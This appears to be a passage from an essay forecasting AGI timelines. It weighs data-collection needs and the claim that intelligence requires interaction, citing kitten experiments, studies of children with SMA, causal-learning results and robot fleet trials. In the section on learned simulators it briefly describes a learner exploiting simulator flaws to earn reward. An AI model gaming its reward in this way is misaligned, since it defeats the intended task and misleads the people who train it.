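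Money is a more serious limit than time. 易 describes a garment worker who gets an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing a camera at her sewing machine. Finished data of this kind sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so 100,000 years of it would cost between $12 billion and $37 billion. A company that expected AGI in return might well pay that, but few would do so just to find out whether the data helps.

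If only data from robots is useful, the starting point is closer to one year of data than 31. Growing from one year of data to 100,000 would take 16.6 doublings. That is about 17 years at one doubling a year, or eight at two, if factories could build enough robots. EgoScale and Generalist AI's results make this case less likely than it looked in 2025.

### Whether a model needs that much

The target of 100,000 years is borrowed from language models, and nobody has shown that a model of movement needs as many hours. Better evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from the amount of data it trains on. The usual form is

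L(D) = (A/D)^α

where *L* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to their results. The larger *α* is, the faster the error falls.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and concluded that robot models also follow scaling laws, and improve faster than language models. In a well-known law for language, *α* is 0.076, which means that halving the error takes about 9,000 times as much text. In Lin and colleagues' study of robots learning single tasks, *α* was between 0.446 and 0.844 for the number of objects and environments in the training data, so two to five times as many would halve the error. The comparison is loose, because failing to predict a word and failing to do a task are different kinds of error, but it suggests that robots may need far less data than Goldberg's analogy implies.

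Zheng and colleagues found a slightly different pattern, in which each doubling of the video lowered the model's error by about the same amount. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that the robot's average completion score also rose, from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 after 20,000, where 1 would mean that the robot finished every task. That is a gain of about 0.095 per doubling. If it continued, the score would reach 1 at about 170,000 hours, or 19 years, of video, and NVIDIA already has six times that much.

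That extrapolation is unreliable because the test covered only five laboratory tasks, and a score that cannot exceed 1 has to level off. NVIDIA trained a later model, GR00T 2, on over 400,000 hours of first-person video, 20 times as much as EgoScale used. According to 易, this raised the model's average progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. The gain is large, but the robot still falls well short of finishing every task.

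Other teams have seen similar trends, though several tested only up to about the same amount of data. *Motus2* (2026) reports steady improvement between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) also tested up to about 20,000 hours, because the team lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment with all 100,000. Generalist AI tested larger amounts and found that its smallest models, with a billion adjustable numbers, soon stopped improving with more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. So a company that collects more recordings also has to pay for a bigger model.

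The variety of the data may matter more than the number of hours. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that robots cope better with unfamiliar places when their training data covers more environments and objects. Lin and colleagues found that further demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping, and Generalist AI found that quality and diversity matter more than volume. The garment worker's thousandth hour at the same machine would therefore improve a model very little, and 22 years of package sorting may be less useful than a few months of recordings from thousands of homes.

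This makes the totals in the table less impressive than they look, but the remaining work easier to divide among many people. Amirian and colleagues collected 10,124 hours from 12,227 people, half of whom recorded for 21 minutes or less. Each new person added another kitchen or workshop. Similarly, JD.com would do better with 17 hours from each of 600,000 people than with 2,000 hours from each of 5,000, and it could finish sooner.

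All these estimates are for robots that do physical work with their hands. Cognitive AGI would probably need less movement data, if it needs any. An insurance assessor, for example, has to know where the water from a leaking dishwasher will go, but doesn't have to know how to tighten the hose. Nobody seems to have estimated how much less data cognitive AGI would need.

Suppose AGI needs the full 100,000 years of data, recordings of people are good enough, and everything else is ready in 2029. Gathering the data would then delay AGI by two or three years if the amount of data doubles twice a year, and by about eight years if it doubles once a year. If everything else is ready only in 2035, the faster rate would cause no delay and the slower one a delay of about two years. If 1,000 years of varied data is enough, JD.com alone would have that much by the spring of 2028, provided it kept to its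 plan, and gathering the data would cause no delay for either date.

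## The claim that general intelligence needs real-time interaction

According to the interaction thesis, a machine trained on every hour of the completed recordings from JD.com's 600,000 people would still lack something general intelligence needs, because it would have seen only other people's actions and never the results of its own.

Defenders of the thesis give three separate reasons for this:

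1. Causes: watching shows which things go together, but in general nobody can tell what causes what unless somebody intervenes.
2. Errors: a learner makes mistakes of its own, and recordings of other people neither contain those mistakes nor show how to recover from them.
3. Coupling: skill consists in continuously adjusting to a world that keeps changing, so a learner cut off from the world has no skill to acquire.

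Of these reasons, only coupling requires real-time interaction. A learner can discover a cause by changing something today and checking the result next week, and it can correct a faulty draft at any time. None of the reasons requires a physical body unless defenders also assume, for example, that the causes and errors that matter exist only in the physical world, which Ma and Narayanan deny.

### Held and Hein's kittens

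The best-known evidence for the thesis is an experiment on kittens. *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) describes raising kittens in the dark for their first two or three months, then letting them see only inside a kind of carousel, for three hours a day. Two kittens at a time were attached to opposite ends of a pivoting bar. One wore a harness and could walk. The other rode in a small box, which a linkage moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both therefore saw much the same surroundings go by in much the same way, but only the walking kitten caused the changes it saw.

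Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use their eyes to guide their bodies. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would put out its paws, and moved an object quickly towards its face to see whether it would blink. They also used a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned floor just beneath one side and far beneath the other. The active kittens put out their paws, blinked, and stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens did not reach out or blink, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one.

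This looks like a direct test of the interaction thesis against the data thesis, because the two kittens received nearly the same visual data. In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other, which makes it harder to attribute the passive kittens' failures to timidity or listlessness.

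After two days of running around in a lit room, however, the passive kittens passed the tests they had failed. In the 1970 experiments, kittens that had been carried needed more hours of walking than kittens that had always walked, but the extra time was short compared with a childhood. If machines resembled kittens in this respect, a system could learn from recordings first and then need only a little practice.

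The result is also hard to reproduce. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others steer a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side, although they had not walked. Kittens that had as much light but less to interest them did not learn this. They concluded that attention, rather than walking, had made the difference. Similarly, Held found that people wearing prisms that shift everything sideways adapted if they walked about but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair, but other researchers found adaptation without any movement. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field thought that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

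Held's own explanation also makes the experiment harder to apply to machines. He thought a kitten learns by matching the commands it sends to its muscles with the changes it then sees. The passive kitten saw the changes but never received the other kitten's commands. A robot dataset contains both, so a machine trained on it gets the information the passive kitten lacked, even though another robot did the moving. The experiment may show only that images are poor training data without a record of the movements that went with them.

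Finally, the tests measured whether kittens could place a paw and avoid a drop. An insurance assessor working at a desk needs neither skill.

### Children who cannot crawl or walk

Evidence from children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) bears much more directly on general intelligence. This genetic disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but leaves sensation normal. Children with type 2 can sit but cannot walk. Without treatment, children with type 1 cannot sit, and some never hold up their heads.

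In most infants, moving around and understanding space develop together. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes a game in which an adult hides a toy in one place several times and then, in full view, hides it in another. Young infants keep searching the first place. At eight and a half months, infants who could crawl or had used a baby-walker were better at the game than those who had never moved around by themselves. If moving around causes the improvement, a child who has never moved around independently should do badly.

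Rivière's experiments found no such problem. The children were between about 20 and 37 months old, had type 2 SMA, and had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In one experiment, researchers hid an object under a cup and turned the tray halfway round before the child searched for it, and 12 children with SMA did as well as healthy children of their age. In another, 14 children with SMA did better than healthy children at finding an object that had moved out of sight. In a third, children with SMA understood words for spatial relations as well as healthy children did and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest to learn.

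The results for type 1 are more mixed. *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reports on 22 children who took a test in which they had to choose the missing piece of a pattern. An examiner pointed to each possible answer, and the child signalled yes or no, with the eyebrows or eyes if necessary. The children's median IQ was 120, and the ten who had never gained control of their heads did no worse than the rest. But the clinic had seen 74 children with the disease, and the study covered only those who were in stable health, could signal yes and no, and had complete records. The test also measures only one kind of reasoning.

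Other researchers have found lower scores. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine studies. Three found normal performance, three found above-average performance in some respects, and three found impairment. Impairment was more common in studies that included type 1. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that intellect was generally preserved in the milder types but varied widely in type 1. In one group of 20 children with type 1, nearly all of whom had started treatment after symptoms appeared, 11 scored below the normal range.

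Lack of movement could explain those low scores, but so could the disease itself. The protein that people with SMA lack also has functions in the developing brain, and many tests require a child to speak or handle things. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate different kinds of movement in 32 treated toddlers with type 1. Toddlers with better hand skills had higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65), but overall strength and movement did not correlate significantly with those scores. Handling objects could help children learn to think, or the same damage could have affected both their hands and their thinking. Some of the cognitive tasks also required the child to reach for something.

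People born without hands help test whether understanding an action requires being able to perform it, because they don't have a disease that might also affect the brain. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) reports that they understand and remember hand actions about as well as anyone else, although one study found that they had worse short-term memory for actions. When they watch someone reach for an object, their eyes move ahead to it, as other people's do. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that people can understand an action without being able to rehearse the movement themselves, though perhaps not without some sensory experience, such as having watched others do it.

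Together, these studies are strong evidence that a person can become intelligent without walking or handling many objects. They are much weaker evidence that interaction is unnecessary, because the children interact all the time. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière describe children with SMA as skilled at getting adults to move things for them, and suggest that they may learn in this way what other children learn by exploring. A child who says "put it behind the cup" and watches what happens has chosen an action and seen its result. A language model can do something similar when it asks a person or another program to carry out a step and reads the reply.

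### Whether a learner can discover causes by watching

Suppose an insurer's records show that 26% of houses with a leak alarm had a leak last year, compared with 14% of houses without one. Alarms might make owners careless, or people might buy alarms because they have old pipes. Say half the houses have old pipes, and 30% of those have a leak each year, compared with 10% of houses with new pipes. If 80% of the houses with old pipes have alarms and only 20% of the others do, the records will show 26% and 14% even if alarms have no effect on leaks.

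If the records don't mention the pipes, they fit both explanations equally well, however many houses they cover. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the insurer fitted an alarm in every house:

| | Alarms make owners careless | Alarms do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| P(leak given alarm), from the records | 26% | 26% |
| P(leak given do(alarm)), if every house gets one | 26% | 20% |

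The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this notation, in which "do" marks an intervention. He argues that a system that only fits observed data, no matter how sophisticated, can learn associations but not the effects of actions. If he is right, a language model that has only read about the world can't determine what would happen if it changed something.

That doesn't follow, because somebody else may have intervened. If the insurer fits alarms in a thousand randomly chosen houses and publishes the results, anyone who reads them can learn that alarms don't cause leaks. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that experimental data don't become observational just because the reader didn't run the experiment. The text that language models learn from is full of reports of interventions, from scientific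 papers to programmers' accounts of finding a bug.

Reading about old experiments might not enable a learner to discover anything new. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training a small network to imitate recordings of an expert. The expert worked on a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed each time. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what happened to the others, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. D had no effect on E in any of the recordings.

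The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where D strongly affected E. The network carried out the experiments, found the new link, and used it to raise E, getting close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whatever action had worked best so far. A second test used ten variables, with a cue marking the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations that were absent from its training.

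They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a written game, one of three features (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the player could alter objects to find out which one. The model read four worked examples that involved only two of the features. It could then work out when the third determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

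So a machine can learn how to experiment by watching, but it must be able to intervene to use what it has learned. This preserves part of the interaction thesis but removes much of the reason to expect a long wait, since the machine doesn't need years of its own experiments before it can do useful ones. The tests were simple, however, with few variables and no feedback loops. The network also had an unlimited supply of recordings, in which the expert always experimented sensibly. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems will develop more reliable strategies if they also train by acting.

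### What a robust agent must know

A mathematical result makes the need for causal knowledge more precise. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes decisions in an environment that other people may alter. They measure its performance by its regret, δ:

δ = expected score of the best possible policy − expected score of the agent's policy

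They prove that if the agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of alterations, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. The model's error grows roughly in proportion to δ when δ is small, and is zero if the agent chooses perfectly. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices.

The leak alarms can illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a house has a leak, so it guesses "leak" whenever it thinks the probability is above a half. Researchers tell it that they have caused leaks in a share *q* of the houses and left the others alone, and they raise *q* until its guess changes. If *p* is the leak rate in the untouched houses, the switch comes when

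(1 − *q*)*p* + *q* = 1/2

If every house has an alarm, an agent that switches at *q* = 0.375 is acting as if *p* were 20%, which would mean that alarms have no effect on leaks. An agent that switches at *q* = 0.324 is acting as if *p* were 26%, which would mean that alarms cause leaks. The researchers can therefore use the switching point to infer what the agent has learned about alarms, without looking inside it.

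Together with the ambiguity of the insurer's records, this implies that an agent trained only on such records isn't guaranteed to cope with every alteration. It would also need either the results of somebody's interventions or some correct assumptions about pipes. More records of the same kind would not remove this limit on passive learning.

But the theorem concerns what a robust agent must have learned, not how it learned it. An agent could have got its causal model by experimenting, by reading about experiments, or by copying another agent's model. The theorem also leaves out the cases that defenders of interaction care about most, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the part of the environment that determines its score. That assumption holds when an agent guesses whether a house has a leak, but not when it pours water.

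Later work covers agents that do change their surroundings. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to environments that involve chance and that the agent can't fully see. These results count against Brooks's claim that competent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, at least for agents with many different goals. But the model may be spread throughout the agent's decision-making rather than being a separate part like Shakey's.

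### Correcting one's own mistakes

A robot that learns by imitation may also not know how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose it learns from recordings of experts how to pour from a jug, and makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. If it recovers immediately, a task of 100 steps will contain one bad step on average. But the experts never let the jug slip, so the recordings don't show what to do when it slips. If the robot stays lost after its first mistake, an average of about 37 of the 100 steps will be bad. In a task of 1,000 steps, it would get about 900 wrong instead of 10.

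Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when a learner copies an expert, the harm from its errors can grow with the square of the task's length. The standard remedy, which they developed with Geoffrey Gordon the following year, is to let the learner act, collect the situations it reaches, and have an expert label each one with the right action. The learner then trains on those labels and tries again.

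This is good evidence that acting helps, and probably the best practical argument for the interaction thesis, but it doesn't show that the interaction must happen in real time. The expert can review the learner's mistakes the next day, and the learner can make them in a simulator. Recordings could also help. Operators recording robot data could be asked to occasionally let the jug slip and then recover it, which would cover the most common mistakes, though perhaps not the strangest.

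Developers already give models this kind of practice for computer work in the later stages of training. A model that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. Models may well need practice with their own errors, but that need won't delay AGI if developers are already meeting it.

### Acting while the world keeps moving

The case for coupling is more philosophical. At the Santa Fe workshop, as Millhouse and colleagues report, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi argued that what a thought is about depends partly on a continuing exchange between the thinker and its surroundings. An animal represents a fly through many mechanisms that keep adjusting to the light, the angle and the results of its own movements, rather than through a single on–off signal. She compared this to how an animal regulates its temperature, which also takes more than one mechanism and can't be understood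 apart from the environment.

Another philosopher, Kenneth Aizawa, replied that patients given drugs that block signals from nerves to muscles can't move but remain conscious and keep thinking. Someone else pointed out that some people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, have written books by blinking. Miracchi answered that a thinker's surroundings may still play a part in what its thoughts are about, despite such exceptional cases.

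She may be right about that, but forecasters care about what a system can do, and someone who can write a book by blinking can do a great deal. However, these people interacted normally with the world for years before they were paralysed, so their cases show only that a thinker can do without rapid movement once it has learned, not whether it could have learned without it.

Some tasks require a system to act in real time. A robot filling a glass with water will spill if it needs two seconds to react, because the water keeps rising while it computes. But the robot doesn't have to learn the task in real time. It could practise in a simulation that runs much faster than reality, or one that pauses while it computes, and pour real water only at the end.

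Most computer work doesn't require real-time interaction. A contract doesn't change while a lawyer reads it, and an assessor can look at photographs of a carpet for as long as the deadline allows. In a telephone negotiation, however, the other person may read meaning into a ten-second pause. A system that handles such calls has to respond quickly and notice when the other person hesitates. Coupling is therefore relevant to some cognitive tasks, though this one requires a voice and a fast computer rather than arms.

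### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the most prominent recent case for learning by interaction. Both specialize in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and does more of whatever earns reward. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award. They argue that AI is leaving an era of human data, in which systems learned mainly by imitating people. They say that good human data is running out and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. For example, a machine trained on the best thinkers of a thousand years ago would have inherited their physics. To overturn it, the machine would have had to make predictions, run experiments and observe the results.

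They expect future agents to differ from the chatbots of the time in four ways:

1. An agent will learn from one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of from short, separate conversations.
2. It will act on and observe its environment directly, and not only exchange text with people.
3. Its rewards will come from results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks, instead of from a person's opinion of its answer.
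4. It will plan and reason in terms of what its actions will do, and not only in the way people reason.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more through trial and error in a formal proof system. So by their own account, a machine can learn from experience with a proof checker. They also want agents that act in the physical world, but their argument doesn't require every intelligent machine to have a body.

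Sutton went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, they have no goal beyond predicting the next word, so nothing in the world can count as success or failure for them. If a user gives an unexpected reply, the model doesn't change to predict better next time. He therefore doubted that language models were even a good place to start.

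The results of AI mathematics in 2026 count against that last doubt. Systems that began by imitating human text, and then practiced in environments that checked their answers, have proved theorems that people could not. This is roughly what Silver and Sutton predicted in their joint essay, and it suggests that imitation followed by experience works very well. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton replied that it is a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions differs from learning how the empirical world behaves. That reply is reasonable, but it limits his criticism to subjects in which a system has to act to find out facts.

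His complaint that models don't learn on the job has held up better. A model can adapt during a conversation or keep notes for later, but the numbers that determine its behaviour usually stay fixed while people use it. A human assessor who misjudges one carpet will judge the next differently without anybody retraining them. If AGI has to learn this way, developers need a method for continual learning. That would be a change to the software, though, and a system in a data centre could use it just as well as a robot could.

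### Whether code, games and the web are enough

A machine without a body may be able to get the interaction it needs from digital environments, depending on which of the three reasons for requiring interaction applies. Digital environments meet some of these requirements better than others.

| Environment | Can the learner test causes? | Does it meet its own errors? | Does the environment change while it thinks? |
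|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes, within mathematics | Yes, at once | No |
| Software | Yes | Yes, often within minutes | Rarely |
| Turn-based game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fast video game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The web | Partly, since other people control most of it | Yes, sometimes after days | Yes, but usually slowly |
| Physical robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fast video game provides all three without requiring a physical body, but the lessons may not carry over to anything outside the game. Someone who thinks only physical interaction is enough needs to argue that digital practice is too narrow, not merely that practice matters.

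*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests one part of this claim by measuring how well a system can learn by acting in an unfamiliar place. It uses small, turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The player has to try actions to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people, so pressing everything at random scores very little. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%.

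At that point, the results fitted Sutton's criticism almost perfectly. Models trained on much of what people have written could do almost nothing in a simple world that nobody had described to them. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% in the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

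These scores count heavily against the version of the claim that requires a physical body, because systems without one learned to explore new environments, infer rules from the results and act on them. They don't refute the interaction thesis, because developers train such models partly by trial and error on computer tasks, and each game requires the model to experiment before it can win. The difference between 70.3% and 100% also shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model, which engineers can improve without giving the model more experience.

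The games are still a limited test. Nothing in them changes until the player acts, so they don't test coupling. Their rules are consistent, every action has a visible effect within moments, and a mistake sets the player back a few moves. A model also doesn't have to remember what it learned in one game when it plays the next, so a perfect score doesn't bear on Sutton's point about continual learning.

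Real work often lacks these conveniences. An assessor who wrongly blames a dishwasher for a ruined carpet may not learn of the mistake until the customer's lawyer writes four months later, and by then many other details of the case will have changed. A machine could learn from such mistakes without a body, but it would have to wait just as long for the feedback.

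## How long learning by interaction would take

If an AI assessor's mistakes show up only after four months, an insurer can't find them sooner by running a thousand copies. The copies would handle a thousand times as many claims, and the insurer could pool the results, but it would still have to wait four months for them. The corrected system would then make new mistakes, including some that the old one never got far enough to make, and the insurer would have to wait again. Recordings can be collected all at once because none depends on another, so a thousand people can film their kitchens in the same week.

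Learning by interaction therefore happens in rounds. In each round the machines act, wait for the results, and update what they have learned:

Time = K × (w + E/(N × s) + u)

*K* is the number of rounds, *w* is the wait for feedback, *E* is the experience each round requires, and *u* is the retraining time. *N* and *s* are the number of machines and their speed, as before. Adding machines shortens only the middle term, and the remaining K × (w + u) is serial time.

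Suppose a skill takes 20 rounds, and each round needs 10,000 machine-months of experience, a month's wait and a week of retraining.

| Machines | Gathering time per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 months | 225 months |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 45 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 27 months |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 25 months |

The waits take 20 months regardless of fleet size, and retraining adds another five. A company could start each round before it has the previous round's results, but its machines would then be operating without having been retrained on those results.

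### How many rounds a learner needs

Nobody knows how many rounds general intelligence would take, but there are results for simpler problems. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that can make a huge number of attempts in each round but can change its strategy only between rounds. The paper proves that in the worst case the number of rounds has to grow with the length of the task. A learner that can't yet get through the early stages sees almost nothing of the later ones, so each round extends its knowledge only a little further into the task. In the video game Breakout, for example, a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. Similarly, patients may drop out of a treatment if its first stage doesn't help, leaving doctors with little data on the second.

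For a task of *H* steps, the minimum number of rounds is roughly proportional to

H / log_d(N × H)

where *N* is now the number of attempts per round and *d* is the number of features that describe a situation. With 1,000 steps, ten features and a million attempts per round, this comes to 111. With a billion attempts per round, it comes to 83. A thousand times as many attempts therefore saves only a quarter of the rounds.

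This is a worst case, though, and Huang and colleagues note that the limit can fall if the learner's starting points already cover most of the situations that matter. Recordings may have a similar effect, because a robot that has watched people finish a task knows something about the last stage before it can complete the first. The data required under the data thesis could therefore also reduce the number of rounds.

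The learning method also makes a large difference. According to *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020), a widely used algorithm changes its strategy between half a million and a million times while learning standard simulated control tasks. An earlier method that learns a model of its environment needs 100 to 300 changes, and the paper's own method succeeds with 5 to 10.

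### Practice inside a computer

The classic example of mass practice is OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself over ten months, according to OpenAI (2019).

The system got this much play by running many games at once, each at about half normal speed (*s* in the formula). Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this speed let them run slightly more than twice as many games at once. The system trained for 180 days of the ten months, which works out at 250 years of play a day, or roughly 180,000 games running side by side (*N*).

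Adding machines sped up learning less than proportionally. Early in training, eight times as much data per update made learning about 2.5 times as fast, although Berner and colleagues suspected that the gain would be larger later on. The data also had to be recent. At first the machines sent data only after finishing a whole game, by which time it could be several hours old and was often useless or even harmful. Even a delay of a few minutes slowed learning significantly.

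The final system therefore fetched an updated strategy about once a minute, or some 260,000 times in 180 days. If each update had required a day's wait for results, training would have taken about 700 years. OpenAI warned that so much experience can be impractical to get outside games and simulations.

The team also spent much of the ten months working out what to do. Training a new system from scratch with the final settings took two months, and the new system won over 98% of its games against the old one. Most of the time saved was invention time, in the sense used earlier.

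Writing software and proving theorems are like Dota in that tests and proof checkers give results quickly, and a company can run as many copies of them as it can pay for.

### Fleets of cars and robots

Physical machines can practise in parallel, but none can practise faster than real time. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 9 million hours, or just over 1,000 years of non-stop driving. OpenAI Five played for the equivalent of that time in four days. Waymo had earlier reported that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, which is about 15 years of driving at the same assumed speed. Ten times as many cars would collect about 150 years a week.

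The 1,000 years includes only miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's software could already drive before the first of those miles, so the total is not an estimate of how much experience driving requires.

Robots that handle objects have learned much faster, because they usually get feedback within minutes on whether they have succeeded. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran 16 two-armed robots for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, on eight tasks that included restocking shelves and brewing tea. All the robots used the same model, which learned from their combined experience. The model's average score, which gives partial credit on the longer tasks, rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overall and from 0.79 to 0.91 on the four longest tasks.

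*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which 96 robots learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Their success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in one working day. People steering the robots by hand succeeded 75% of the time. The fleet logged 660 robot-hours that day, which would take one robot about four months of 40-hour weeks. With the same time per robot, a fleet of 16 reached 86.7%, and a fleet of eight ended up worse than it started.

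The robots didn't wait for one another. The researchers calculated from the day's records that the fleet would have collected only a third as much experience if every update had waited for one attempt from each robot, because some robot was nearly always slow or out of action. But more frequent updates didn't always help. In tests with 16 robots, the success rate was 75% when they received a new strategy every 100 training steps, 86.7% at every 500 and 80% at every 1,500. The researchers suggest that very frequent updates may leave too little experience with each version.

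These are impressive results for a few hours' work, but the conditions were favourable. The robots started from models that had already learned from human demonstrations, and they practised a short list of tasks in prepared settings. In the 96-robot trial, people reset the table after each attempt and recorded whether it had succeeded, and nobody had to wait to find out whether the phone arrived intact. If a loosely packed phone breaks in the post and the customer complains two weeks later, using more robots does not make that feedback arrive any sooner.

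### Learned simulators

A simulator can shorten the time spent waiting for results as well as the time spent practising. A simulated parcel, for example, arrives as soon as the computer has calculated its journey. Engineers have struggled to write simulators that model friction and contact accurately. A world model avoids some of that work by learning from recordings how scenes change.

Self-driving cars are probably the furthest along. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would pick up in an imagined situation. By then Waymo's software had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, which is at least ten virtual miles for each real one. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo adapted the model from Genie 3, which had already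 learned from a vast range of videos. Waymo's model can therefore simulate events that its cars have never encountered.

An agent can also practise inside a model it has learned. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft. It learned to predict the results of each action, then practised by trial and error inside those predictions. It could then mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a landscape that changes with each new game.

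Current world models can stand in for a street or a game world for a while. Genie 3's worlds last a few minutes. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, told 蒋's source that the basic framework for household robots now exists and that what remains is data, computing power and deployment. But he also said models have a serious gap in predicting how a situation will develop over a long period, rather than in the next instant. Predicting mould in a cupboard or a phone broken in the post requires looking that far ahead.

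Errors build up over such stretches because each prediction starts from the last one. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong in any second and never recovers, 94% of its simulated minutes will be free of errors, but only 3% of its simulated hours. LeCun's similar calculation about language models failed because a system can check a proof and repair it, whereas a simulated pour can be checked only by doing a real one.

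The learner can make this worse because it does more of whatever earns reward. If the simulated water sometimes stays in a tilted jug, the learner may learn to tilt the jug in exactly that way. A model can also predict familiar cases well and fail on unfamiliar ones. 蒋 cites a 2024 study of a language model trained on directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when asked for a detour. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute adds that current AI systems can't estimate how uncertain their own predictions are, so a learner may get no warning that its practice has become worthless.

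A partial remedy is to keep the simulated stretches short and start them from real events. In one of Waymo's examples, the simulation follows a real event at first, then switches to generated images as a car comes the wrong way down the road. This works well for dangers that unfold in seconds. For slower ones, a company would have to test the robot in the real world every so often, see where the results differ from the simulation, and correct the model. A good world model can therefore replace most of the real-world experience in each round and reduce the number of rounds, but some rounds still have to happen in real time.

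### Whether machines can learn faster than people

The most pessimistic published estimate of these waits is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay by the forecasters Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten things that must go right by 2043 and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%. One of the ten is that somebody invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans. They give this a 40% chance, which they suspect is too generous.

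Their argument has four steps:

1. People learn almost everything important by acting, seeing what happens and trying again.
2. For skilled work this takes 20 to 30 years, and it is the only way of producing such skill that we know works.
3. Its pace depends on the order of the lessons, so faster computers don't help much. A machine can't bake a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each, any faster than a cook can.
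4. So even if the algorithms and chips for AGI were ready by 2043, the artificial chemists and lawyers would not finish their training until 2073.

They ask the reader to imagine raising a child strapped to a chair, with films, sounds and tastes but no chance to act, and then expecting the child to stand up and go to college. That example is about human brains, but the essay also lists three ways machines might escape the limit: copies that share what they learn, training on huge collections of recordings, and simulation. Their 40% estimate is the chance that some combination of these, or something else, will work in time.

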